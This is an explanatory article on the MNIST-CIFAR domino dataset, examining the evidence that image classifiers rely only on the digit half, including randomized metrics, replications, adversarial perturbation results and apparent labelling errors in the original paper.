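# MNIST-CIFAR domino images: do neural networks really ignore the CIFAR half?

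## How the images are built and what they test

An MNIST-CIFAR domino image is a small picture with a handwritten digit in its top half and a colour photograph in its bottom half. Researchers train neural networks on these images to find out which half a network relies on when either is enough to predict the label. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are corrected in small steps during training on labelled examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built the dataset for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) and reported that four standard image networks used only the digit. They called this extreme simplicity bias, meaning that a network relies only on the simplest predictive feature and does not respond to more complex features that predict equally well. The domino name appears in later papers such as *Agree to Disagree* (2022),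 which is about getting networks to learn different clues from the same data and calls the dataset "MC-Dominoes".

### Building one image

The top half comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was for years the first exercise in image recognition. It has 60,000 training images in ten classes, 0 to 9, each greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Michael Nielsen, who writes on machine learning, notes that many people now regard it as too small and simple to take seriously. The bottom half comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test photographs in each.

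MNIST zeros and ones are much easier to tell apart than CIFAR automobiles and trucks. A zero is usually blank in the centre, where a one has a stroke, so a few pixels are enough to distinguish most of them. Automobiles and trucks vary in colour, angle and background, and no single pixel separates them.

The digit is four pixels shorter and four pixels narrower than the photograph, so rows and columns of zeros (black) pad it to 32 by 32. It also has one brightness value per pixel, while the photograph has separate red, green and blue values, so the digit's values are copied into all three colour channels. Stacking the digit above the photograph gives an input of 3 x 64 x 32 (channels, rows, columns). Half of these 6,144 numbers come from each source, although the digit's half contains the same picture three times.

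The label depends on the classes of the two halves. In the main version, images with any 0 above any automobile form class −1, and images with any 1 above any truck form class +1. The paper's supplement lists two other pairings, which Shah and colleagues used to check that their result did not depend on one choice of classes.

| Version | Class −1 | Class +1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (main) | 0 above automobile | 1 above truck |
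| B | 1 above automobile | 4 above truck |
| C | 0 above airplane | 1 above ship |

The check is narrow because every version has vehicles in the bottom half, and version C uses the same digits as version A.

### An unexplained count

Shah and colleagues say the dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. But two CIFAR-10 classes contain only 10,000 training and 2,000 test photographs, and two MNIST digits have only about 12,000 training images.

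The dataset could reach 50,000 images by using each photograph about five times, with a different digit above it each time. The figures might instead describe CIFAR-10 as a whole, which has exactly 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. This second explanation is plausible because *Delving Deep into Simplicity Bias for Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023), which builds dominoes from all ten classes, gives the same two totals and the same image size. Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies which explanation is correct, and the linked code, which should show this, was not accessible, so it is still unclear whether the dataset repeats photographs.

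The answer probably matters little for the main finding. Repetition adds no new automobiles or trucks, so a network would have at most 10,000 different photographs to learn from either way. But it does affect the precision of the test scores, since an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point on 10,000 separate images and a little over one point on 2,000.

### Why this is a test

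In the original dataset, the digit predicts the label perfectly and the photograph predicts it almost perfectly. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reaches 95.4% accuracy when trained only to distinguish automobiles from trucks. A network could therefore fit nearly all the training data using the digit, the photograph or a mixture of the two, and the labels don't favor either half. If networks still consistently learn to rely on the same half, the cause must be the relative difficulty of the halves and how networks learn.

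There is also a reason to expect a good classifier to use both. The margin of a classifier is the smallest distance that any input must move before the prediction flips, and a larger margin means more resistance to small disturbances. Suppose, to strip the problem down, that each half supplied a single number, $x_1$ for the digit and $x_2$ for the photograph, equal to $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. A rule that looks only at the sign of $x_1$ has its boundary at $x_1 = 0$, a distance of 1 from every example. A rule that looks at the sign of $x_1 + x_2$ has its boundary at a distance of

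$$\frac{|x_1 + x_2|}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

The second rule makes no more mistakes than the first, and the input must change 41% more to fool it. With $d$ such clues the distance grows to $\sqrt{d}$, and Shah and colleagues argue similarly for artificial datasets with many features. The 41% is an illustration, not a forecast for dominoes, because real photographs can't be reduced to a single number. Earlier theory had shown that linear networks (those whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs) end up with the largest available margin when a straight boundary can separate the classes. If that result extended to larger networks, we would expect them to combine the halves.

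Calling the digit the "simple" half rests on an analogy. In their artificial data, Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify perfectly, and the simplest feature needs only one. They match the digit to that linear feature and the photograph to the features that need several pieces, but they do not count the pieces for either image. In the reviews NeurIPS posted for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10 and called the assumption "intuitive but not otherwise justified". The assumption seems safe enough to work with for zeros against ones and automobiles against trucks.

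### What researchers measure

A trained network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2 for truck and −1 for automobile become about 95% and 5%. Accuracy is the share of images for which the right class gets the highest score. It doesn't depend on the margin, so the probabilities a network assigns to its answers could fall a lot without changing its accuracy.

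AUC, the "area under the curve", measures how well the network's scores rank one class above the other. Many papers use the term for a curve of true against false alarms, but Shah and colleagues use the precision-recall curve. If trucks are the class to find, precision is the share of images labelled "truck" that really are trucks, and recall is the share of all trucks that the network labels "truck". Both change with the cut-off score for labelling an image "truck", and plotting one against the other gives the curve. The area is 1.0 when every truck scores higher than every automobile, and about 0.5 when the scores are uninformative and the classes are equally common. AUC can be perfect even when accuracy is poor. If a network scores every truck above every automobile but its cut-off is far too low, it will label every image "truck" and be right on half of them.

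To find out which half of the image these numbers depend on, the experimenter randomizes one half so that it no longer predicts the label. An MNIST-randomized test keeps each photograph and its label but replaces the digit with one drawn from the dataset regardless of class. The new digit matches the label half the time, so a network that uses only the digit falls to 50% accuracy, while one that uses only the photograph scores as before. A CIFAR-randomized test replaces the photograph in the same way. Shah and colleagues count a network as relying exclusively on the digit if randomizing the digit brings accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and shuffles the logits between the classes, and randomizing the photograph leaves accuracy, AUC and the logits unchanged.

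These measurements all use the network's output. Another kind examines numbers inside the network, which are also called "features", in a second sense of the word. The layers before the last one turn each image into a list of these internal features, and the last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of them. An internal feature can carry information about the photograph and still have almost no influence on the answer if the last layer gives it a weight near zero.

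Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, test for such information by freezing the network's weights and training a logistic regression classifier to predict the CIFAR class from the network's internal features. The classifier's accuracy on new images is the decoded accuracy. The images for this step need every combination of digit and CIFAR class in equal numbers, because otherwise the classifier could use the digit to predict the CIFAR class. Kirichenko and colleagues set aside 20% of their training data to supply these balanced images. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025), which describes MNIST-CIFAR as the standard test for simplicity bias, recommends training the classifier on MNIST-randomized images for much the same reason.

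### Later versions of the dataset

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) both still use the original pairing, with zeros and automobiles in one class and ones and trucks in the other. Other researchers have changed the design, most often by making the digit a less reliable predictor of the class.

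Kirichenko and colleagues label each image by its photograph, and the digit matches that label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. They call this share the strength of the correlation. In a training set of 10,000 images, the digit would be wrong in 100 images at 99% and in 500 at 95%. A network can get those images right only by using the photograph or by memorising them individually. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) uses the 95% version to compare SGD and Adam, two common training algorithms.

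These papers call the photograph the core feature and the digit the spurious one. When the digit matches the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the training data support this distinction, because the photograph always matches. At 100%, both always match, so the data give no reason to prefer the photograph. Relying on the digit is then consistent with every training example, and it is scored as an error on the test set because the experimenters decided that the photograph defines the label.

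That test set has four groups of equal size: zero with automobile, one with truck, zero with truck, and one with automobile. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A network that always follows the digit gets the first two groups right and the last two wrong, so its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues also measure core-only accuracy by replacing the digit half with black and testing again.

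The bottom half also varies. In one dataset it shows a handwritten 7 or 9, and in another a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both pairs are easier to tell apart than automobiles and trucks, so the comparison shows whether the difficulty of the bottom half matters when the digit on top stays the same.

Other variants use ten classes instead of two, so random guessing is right 10% of the time instead of 50%. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, pair digit 0 with the first CIFAR-10 class, digit 1 with the second, and so on. Their test images combine digits and photographs at random and take the label from the photograph. *Delving Deep into Simplicity Bias for Long-Tailed Image Recognition* uses the same ten pairs but makes some classes up to 100 times rarer than others in training.

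*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) changes the original design the most. Each digit narrows the label to a subset of CIFAR-10 classes, and the photograph determines which of those classes is correct. The digit alone is not enough to solve this task, though the photograph alone could be, so a network that does well must use the photograph. Results from this version therefore do not directly show whether networks ignore the photograph when the digit alone is enough.

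There are three readings of the evidence. Shah and colleagues hold that the trained networks depend only on the digit and are invariant to the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that the predictions can depend entirely on the digit but argue that the networks still encode something about the photograph. A third reading is that networks rely completely on the digit only in an extreme case, where the digit always matches the label and the photograph is much harder to learn.

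## The evidence that networks use only the digit

Shah and colleagues claim that a trained network can "exclusively rely on the simplest feature and remain invariant to all predictive complex features". In a domino image, the simplest feature is the digit half and the only complex feature is the CIFAR half. Exclusive reliance implies invariance, because an output that depends only on the digit can't respond to the CIFAR half, but they test for each separately.

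### The randomized metrics

The tests work for any group of input numbers, which Shah and colleagues call $S$. The remaining numbers are $S^c$. For domino images, $S$ is the 3,072 numbers of the digit half and $S^c$ is the 3,072 numbers of the CIFAR half. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of labelled images, and let $\mathcal{D}^S$ be the distribution of digit halves on their own, without labels. The experimenter makes two independent draws,

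$$\big((x^S, x^{S^c}),\, y\big) \sim \mathcal{D} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{x}^S \sim \mathcal{D}^S,$$

and keeps $\big((\bar{x}^S, x^{S^c}),\, y\big)$. The photograph and the label come from one image and the digit comes from another. Images made this way follow the $S$-randomized distribution, $\overline{\mathcal{D}}^S$. The $S$-randomized accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\overline{\mathcal{D}}^S}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = y\}\big].$$

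The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is the share of right answers. The $S$-randomized AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve for the network's scores on the same distribution. These are called the MNIST-randomized accuracy and AUC when $S$ is the digit half, and the CIFAR-randomized accuracy and AUC when $S$ is the photograph.

The MNIST-randomized test replaces the top half of each test image with one drawn at random from a pool in which about half the digits are ones, but keeps the CIFAR half and the label. For example, a zero above an automobile, which has the label −1, may become a one above the same automobile, still labelled −1. A network that uses only the digit then outputs +1, which counts as an error. Over the whole test set, such errors reduce its accuracy to about 50%. Its AUC is also about 0.5, because its scores are no longer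 related to the labels.

For the CIFAR-randomized test, the experimenter goes back to the original image, keeps the zero and the label −1, and replaces the photograph with a randomly chosen one, say of a truck. The digit-only network correctly outputs −1, with the same logits as for the original image, because the digit has not changed.

Both draws in this example produce an image whose halves disagree, and in both the label stays with the half that the experimenter kept. More generally, the two tests use the same mixture of images, half with matching halves and half with conflicting ones, and differ only in which half supplies the label. This links their accuracies. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy on images with matching halves, and let $r$ be the share of conflicting images for which it outputs the digit's class. Then

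$$\text{CIFAR-randomized accuracy} = \frac{a + r}{2}, \qquad \text{MNIST-randomized accuracy} = \frac{a + 1 - r}{2},$$

and the two add up to $a + \tfrac{1}{2}$. If $a$ is close to 1, a network that uses only the digit gets about 100% on the CIFAR-randomized test and 50% on the MNIST-randomized test. A network that outputs the digit's class for half of the conflicting images and the photograph's class for the other half gets about 75% on both. So once we know the standard accuracy, either randomized accuracy tells us the other, apart from sampling noise.

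AUC can reveal use of the photograph that accuracy misses. A network could always output the digit's class but, among images with the same digit, score every truck higher than every automobile. Its CIFAR-randomized accuracy would be 100% and its MNIST-randomized accuracy 50%, as if it ignored the photograph, and its CIFAR-randomized AUC would be 1.00. But its MNIST-randomized AUC would be about 0.80, because the photograph would affect the order of the scores.

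Shah and colleagues combine accuracy, AUC and logits into one criterion. Applied to the digit, it is:

| Half that the experimenter redraws | Accuracy | AUC | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.50 | 0.50 | randomly shuffled between the classes |
| Photograph | same as standard accuracy | same as standard AUC | essentially identical to the originals |

Blanking out the digit is simpler than redrawing it but can mislead, because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, a network can still base its prediction mainly on the empty top half. A one typically has fewer white pixels than a zero, so an empty half may look more like a one. Redrawing the digit avoids this problem because the top half always contains a real digit. The new pairing of digit and photo may still be unfamiliar to the network, since no training image in the original dataset has a one above an automobile.

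### Four networks and three pairings

The experiment used four convolutional networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image to detect edges, textures and larger shapes. These four differ mainly in how their layers connect. MobileNetV2 is a light design for phones, and GoogLeNet applies filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet50 has connections that let signals skip layers, and DenseNet121 passes each layer's output to every later layer in its block.

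Shah and colleagues trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of images. The learning rate, which sets the size of these adjustments, started at 0.05 and fell to a fifth of its previous value every 30 epochs (passes through the training set). Training lasted at most 500 epochs and stopped early if the training loss fell below 0.01. The researchers did not use data augmentation, such as the randomly cropped or flipped copies that are common in CIFAR training.

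They then repeated the test on all three class pairings. The standard and CIFAR-randomized AUCs were the same for every pairing, so each needs only one column here:

| Network | Standard AUC (A, B and C) | CIFAR-randomized AUC (A, B and C) | MNIST-randomized AUC, A | MNIST-randomized AUC, B | MNIST-randomized AUC, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
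| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The MNIST-randomized AUCs are far below the 0.80 of the imaginary network above. They average about 0.52, and none is below 0.50. The small excess over 0.50 could come from how the area is estimated or from the networks making weak use of the photograph. Shah and colleagues give a spread of ± 0.00 for every standard and CIFAR-randomized AUC, and spreads between ± 0.01 and ± 0.03 for the MNIST-randomized ones. These presumably describe variation between training runs, but the paper doesn't define them or give the number of runs.

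The table covers four architectures and three pairings, but only one optimizer. Shah and colleagues also tried other optimizers (Adam and RMSProp), other activation functions and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They report these checks only for small fully connected networks on artificial data, so the paper's claim that the bias persists across optimizers and regularization methods has less support for images than for artificial data.

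### A mislabelled column

Shah and colleagues report randomized accuracies for the image networks only in a comparison with adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images). After ordinary SGD training, the figures are 49.3% for MobileNetV2, 49.4% for DenseNet121 and 50.1% for ResNet50, in a column headed "CIFAR10-Randomized Accuracy". If that heading were correct, the networks would fail when the photograph changed, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

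The heading is almost certainly a mistake for "MNIST-randomized accuracy". All three networks have a standard accuracy of at least 99.9%, so their two randomized accuracies must add up to about 150%. A CIFAR-randomized accuracy near 50% would therefore require an MNIST-randomized accuracy near 100%, and the networks would have to distinguish automobiles from trucks almost perfectly by the photograph alone. GoogLeNet reaches only 95.4% when trained for that task. The AUCs in the table above also contradict the heading.

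### Could the networks have learned the photographs?

GoogLeNet's 95.4% accuracy shows that it can learn to tell automobiles from trucks. If it couldn't, its failure to use the CIFAR half would not be evidence of a preference for simple features. Shah and colleagues don't give a figure for the other three networks, but all three are capable image classifiers, and it would be surprising if any of them failed at this task.

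A closer control would keep the domino format but randomize the digit during training, so that the top half is still a distraction but only the photograph predicts the label. Farndale and colleagues use this kind of design in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, where they train and evaluate networks on images with the digit randomized, with the photograph randomized, and with neither randomized. Their ResNets learn without labels, by matching two altered copies of the same image, so the comparison doesn't transfer directly to classifiers trained on labels. Still, 95.4% is so far above chance that an uninformative top half seems unlikely to make the photographs unlearnable.

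The control also shows that the digit predicts the label better than the photograph does. A classifier that uses only the photograph is wrong on about one test image in 22, while one that uses only the digit can be nearly perfect. A network could therefore use the digit partly because it is more reliable, and the image experiment does not separate this effect from that of the digit's simplicity.

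Shah and colleagues did separate simplicity from reliability on artificial data. They built a dataset in which the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 more complex features could give 100%. Fully connected networks trained on it reached 94% to 95% test accuracy. Randomizing all the complex features left this almost unchanged, while randomizing the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. In that setting, then, preferring the simple feature lowered accuracy, so greater reliability can't explain the preference. They did not run an equivalent experiment on domino images, which would require making the digit a worse predictor than the photograph.

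### The logit plots

Accuracy and AUC can both stay at their maximum while a network's scores change. For example, if randomizing the photographs lowered the logit of every truck image from 8 to 4, the truck logits could still all be higher than the automobile logits. Shah and colleagues therefore also plot the distribution of logits for images labeled +1. They expected that randomizing the photographs might at least bring the scores of the two classes closer together.

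When the photographs are replaced with new ones, the distribution of logits "essentially" overlaps the original, but when the digits are replaced, the logits are shuffled between the classes. A network that used only the digit would produce this pattern, because about half of the images labelled +1 would now contain a zero and get the logits that images with a zero normally get.

Readers have to judge the overlap from a figure, because Shah and colleagues give no numerical distance between the distributions. They also don't report the average change in the logits of individual images, so a small effect of the photograph could go unnoticed. The plots make a large effect unlikely.

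The caption of Figure 3(a) swaps the two conditions. It describes the logits as essentially identical after the simplest feature is randomized and as shuffled after the complex features are randomized, which would mean that the networks ignore the digit. The main text, the criterion in the paper's Table 1 and part (b) of the same caption all have it the other way round. Part (b) gives an AUC of 0.5 when the simplest feature is randomized and 1.0 when the complex features are. The preprint by Shah and colleagues contains the same error, so comparing the two versions won't resolve the discrepancy.

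### Replications

A published NeurIPS 2020 review described the domino images as a clear demonstration of simplicity bias. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different kinds of networks. The closest replication is in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, where Zhang and colleagues randomize each half of the image in turn. They use ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them, whereas the four networks in the 2020 experiment slide filters over the image.

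Zhang and colleagues also trained a second copy with a penalty on complexity. The penalty follows the network's output along a straight line between two images, fits a polynomial to it and discourages the higher-degree terms. They expected that this might not help on domino images, because it rewards simple functions and the digit is already the simple option. The results were:

| ViT-Tiny training | Standard accuracy | MNIST-randomized accuracy | CIFAR-randomized accuracy |
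|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.85% | 48.05% | 99.85% |
| With the complexity penalty | 99.90% | 47.95% | 99.90% |

Both networks behave as if they use only the digit. The penalty made almost no difference, but the ordinary network already relied on the digit so completely that the experiment could hardly have shown an increase.

The scores slightly below 50% are probably due to chance. The test set probably had 2,000 images, because every figure in the table is a multiple of 0.05% and CIFAR-10 has 2,000 test photographs of automobiles and trucks. On a test of that size, the accuracy of a digit-only network would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so 48.05% is less than two standard errors below 50%. Using the photographs correctly would also raise the score. If the test set had 2,000 images, the ordinary network made three errors both before and after the photographs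 changed, as it would if it had misread three digits.

These results are accuracies only, with no AUCs, logits or repeated runs. They extend the 2020 result to a different architecture, but they don't rule out that the photograph changes the scores without changing the predicted class.

David Yunis used a harsher test in his thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. He replaced one half of each image with a half from the opposite class, rather than a random one, so that the two halves always conflicted. A network that uses only the digit should then be wrong on nearly 100% of images when the digits are swapped, compared with about 50% under random replacement, and its error should not change when the photographs are swapped. Yunis found both results in a four-layer fully connected network.

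This network has a separate weight for every input number, so it does not apply the same filters to the digit and the photograph. Relying only on the digit therefore doesn't require convolution. Yunis also typically trained for 2,000 epochs, four times the maximum in the 2020 experiment. He got much the same result with Muon, an optimizer that puts relatively more emphasis on less prominent features. The original image experiments used only SGD, so this partly addresses whether the result depends on the optimizer.

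Researchers have also tested versions with ten classes, but the evidence that networks rely completely on the digit is weaker there. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that their network relies "mainly" on the digit. Its accuracy on images with randomly combined halves did not increase late in training, so longer training did not make it use the photograph more. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) instead replaces one half with an average image. This removes the information in that half, but an average of many digits is a blur unlike anything in the training set. A network could fail because the blur is unfamiliar, even if it had learned something from the photograph. Replacing the digit with a randomly chosen real one therefore gives better evidence.

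These tests might produce the same result for any network, even one that uses the photograph. Yunis provides a check, because he also trained networks that came to use it. After each round of training, he identified the three strongest input directions in each layer's weights, meaning the combinations of inputs that the layer responds to most strongly. He then trained a new network from scratch and prevented it from using those directions. Over successive rounds, this blocked more of the ways to read the digit.

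In the early rounds, swapping the photographs made no difference to the error. In later rounds, it produced errors above 60%, while the error from swapping the digits fell below 50%. The later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary validation images, as we would expect if they were relying on the photograph, the harder half. The swap test can therefore detect reliance on the photograph, and it detected none in the network that Yunis trained normally.

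## What small changes to the digit show

Besides swapping whole digits or photographs, Shah and colleagues tested small changes to the image designed to make a network answer wrongly. If a network uses only the digit, the most effective small change should fall almost entirely on the digit half.

### Robust accuracy and universal perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to fool a network. A budget limits the size of the change, which researchers measure in different ways. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input numbers. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one number, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.30 lets an experimenter change every number by up to 0.30 at once.

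Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still gets right after the worst change within the budget $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\hat{x}-x\|\le\delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x})=y\}\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 only if the network is right for every allowed version $\hat{x}$ of the image. Nobody can check them all, so researchers search for a change that makes the network wrong, taking small steps that each go in a direction that increases the network's error. If such a change exists but the search doesn't find it, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

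A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that tends to flip the prediction when added to any image. In a linear network with two classes, adding the same change to every image shifts every score by the same amount, which pushes all the images towards one class. The network still classifies images from that class correctly, so accuracy can fall only to about 50%.

A network that relies on one half of the image should be easy to fool, because an attacker has to change only that half. In Shah and colleagues' artificial data, an attacker must alter a sizeable fraction of the features to fool a classifier that averages the evidence from all of them. If the network uses only the simplest feature, a change of fixed size is enough, however many other features still indicate the right class.

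Networks trained only on photographs are also easy to fool with small changes, so we can't infer from a network's fragility that it ignores half of its input. We also need to know which half of the image the change is in.

### The DenseNet121 perturbation

Shah and colleagues computed a universal perturbation under an $\ell_2$ budget for DenseNet121, one of their four networks. They report that 99.3% of the budget went to MNIST pixels. An even spread would have put 50% there, since the two halves are the same size. They also say that the perturbation changes only a few pixels of the digit and none of the photograph, although their figure implies that 0.7% of the budget went to the photograph.

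We would expect this from a network that uses only the digit, since a few pixels are enough to distinguish most zeros from ones. It also matches their results on artificial data, where 99.6% of the budget went to the simplest feature in one dataset and 99.9% in another. Three different kinds of network had essentially the same universal perturbation on that data. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. They do not report whether DenseNet121's perturbation for the dominoes also fools the other three networks. It should if all four rely on the same few pixels.

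The result comes from one network, and neither the caption nor the accompanying discussion gives the size of the perturbation or the accuracy that remained. It also lacks a comparison with a network known to use the photograph. An experimenter could train one by randomizing the digits, then compute its universal perturbation in the same way. If most of that perturbation were in the CIFAR half, that would show that the method can detect reliance on photographs.

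### How much influence 99.3% allows

Shah and colleagues don't convert the 99.3% into a measure of how sensitive the network is to each half. The estimate below is not theirs, and it assumes that the network is approximately linear for small changes. Let $s$ be the truck logit minus the automobile logit, and let $v_M$ and $v_C$ be the changes to the digit half and the CIFAR half. Then

$$s(x+v) \approx s(x) + g_M \cdot v_M + g_C \cdot v_C,$$

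where the gradients $g_M$ and $g_C$ list how fast the score changes with each input number. For a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, the score moves most when the change is proportional to the gradient. The best perturbation therefore has $v_M = c\,g_M$ and $v_C = c\,g_C$ for the same constant $c$, which gives

$$\frac{\|g_C\|}{\|g_M\|} = \frac{\|v_C\|}{\|v_M\|}.$$

The ratio depends on what the 99.3% is a share of, and neither the paper nor its supplement defines this.

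| Possible meaning of 99.3% | CIFAR gradient as a share of the digit gradient |
|---|---|
| Share of the squared norm, $\|v_M\|^2/\|v\|^2$ | $\sqrt{0.007/0.993} \approx 8.4\%$ |
| Share of the norm, $\|v_M\|/\|v\|$ | $\sqrt{1-0.993^2}/0.993 \approx 11.9\%$ |
| Share of the two halves' norms added together | $0.007/0.993 \approx 0.7\%$ |

The squared norm seems the most natural choice because the squared norms of the two halves add up to that of the whole change. With the plain norm, the halves' shares would be 99.3% and 11.8%, which add up to more than 100%.

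At 8.4%, if a change to the digit along its gradient moved the score by 10 units, a change of the same size to the photograph along its own gradient would move the score by about 0.8. Replacing the photograph with a random one would usually have less effect than a change of that size could, because a random change rarely lines up with the gradient. The network would almost never change its answer, but the photograph would still slightly affect the score.

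A non-zero gradient wouldn't show that the network had learned anything about trucks. Networks start from random weights, so some sensitivity to the photograph could be left over from the start of training.

### What a universal perturbation can miss

The estimate assumes the gradient is the same for every image. In a real network the gradient varies, and a small universal perturbation roughly follows the average, which could hide some of the network's use of the photograph.

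MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the pixels that separate a zero from a one are in much the same place in every image. Photographs vary more, so brightening a given pixel might make one photograph look more like a truck and another less, and these effects partly cancel when averaged.

In an extreme case, the digit gradient would be identical for every image, while the CIFAR gradient would be just as large but point in an unrelated direction each time. Averaging over $n$ images would then shrink the CIFAR gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. With 142 images, it would already be only 8.4% as large as the digit gradient, and the digit half would account for 99.3% of the squared norm. Yet the network would be equally sensitive to both halves of each individual image.

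The effects don't cancel completely across real photographs, since researchers have found universal perturbations that fool ordinary photograph classifiers. Still, the 99.3% measures only influence that is consistent across images. Perturbations tailored to each image would avoid the averaging, but Shah and colleagues don't report how those divide between the halves.

### Changes of up to 0.30 per pixel

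Shah and colleagues measured robust accuracy on dominoes using tailored perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.30. They compared ordinary SGD training with adversarial training, which used a 40-step search to find harmful perturbations. They tested three of the four networks, leaving out GoogLeNet.

| Network | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
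|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

The collapse to zero doesn't show which half of the image the ordinary networks use. The definition of robust accuracy allows changes anywhere in the image, and Shah and colleagues mention no restriction to the digit. If a network used only the photograph, its accuracy would almost certainly collapse too. Researchers usually attack CIFAR-10 classifiers with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 0.03, a tenth of the one here, and even that defeats most ordinarily trained networks.

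Attacking one half at a time would be more informative. If a network kept nearly all its accuracy under the worst changes to the photograph, that would be stronger evidence of invariance than if it did so with random photographs, because the experimenter would have searched for the photograph most likely to change the answer.

Shah and colleagues also use their perturbation results to argue more broadly that extreme simplicity bias explains why neural networks in general are vulnerable to small changes. Two of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected. One called most of this part "speculation that is not truly supported by the data" and suggested moving it to a discussion section. Another accepted simplicity bias as one possible cause of fragility but saw no support for calling it the cause in other datasets. The objections seem right for dominoes, because the experiment has no network that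 uses both halves and so can't show that using both would have prevented the collapse.

### Why adversarial training might keep to the digit

The adversarially trained networks are more informative, because few features of an image survive changes of 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do with this budget, a fully white pixel in a stroke has the value 1 and the background has the value 0. The worst allowed changes bring these to 0.7 and 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them.

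Photographs have much less contrast between the classes. An attacker can make any two pixels identical if they differ by 0.6 or less, which in most places would be enough to make an automobile and a truck look the same. A network that keeps 98% to 99% accuracy under such changes is probably using the digit.

Adversarial training at this budget therefore does little to favor learning the photograph, because the digit alone supports almost perfect robust accuracy and leaves at most two percentage points to gain. Shah and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not encourage networks to learn the complex features, which is true of these networks. But the experiment would have been a better test if learning the photograph could have made them noticeably more robust.

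Shah and colleagues came closer to such a test on artificial data with ten simple and ten complex features. The complex features had the larger margins, and a classifier needed them to withstand $\ell_2$ changes above about 0.30. Networks trained against smaller changes became robust using only the simple features, while training against larger changes failed and accuracy fell to 50%. No network reached a level of robustness that required the complex features, but this may be due more to the difficulty of adversarial training than to a preference for simplicity. They attribute the failures to problems with optimization.

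Other work gives a reason to doubt that adversarial training would help. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi studied linear regression on data with separate core and spurious features, and found that adversarial training with $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budgets (the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes) increases reliance on the spurious features. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this happens only when the spurious features have the larger scale. If we treat the digit as spurious, its high contrast plausibly gives it the larger scale. The comparison is loose because domino networks are not linear, and the ordinary ones already relied on the digit so heavily that adversarial training could add little.

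### The "CIFAR10-Randomized Accuracy" column

Shah and colleagues checked whether adversarial training changed which half the networks used. They report the randomized accuracies in the same table, under the heading already noted as a probable mistake. The adversarially trained networks score 49.3% (MobileNetV2), 50.1% (DenseNet121) and 49.9% (ResNet50), almost the same as after ordinary training. In the caption, they cite these figures as evidence that the networks rely exclusively on the digit. As with the ordinary networks, that conclusion holds only if the figures are MNIST-randomized accuracies.

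The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks is an independent reason to believe the caption. If the heading were correct, these networks would have to follow the photograph whenever the two halves disagreed. They would then be right on at least 98% of attacked images while relying on the half that an attacker can most easily disguise.

The heading may have an innocent explanation. Shah and colleagues might have replaced the photographs, as the heading indicates, but scored each answer against the class of the new photograph. A digit-only network would get about 50% on that test too. The two procedures are the same measurement, because both produce the same mixture of matching and conflicting images and take the label from the photograph.

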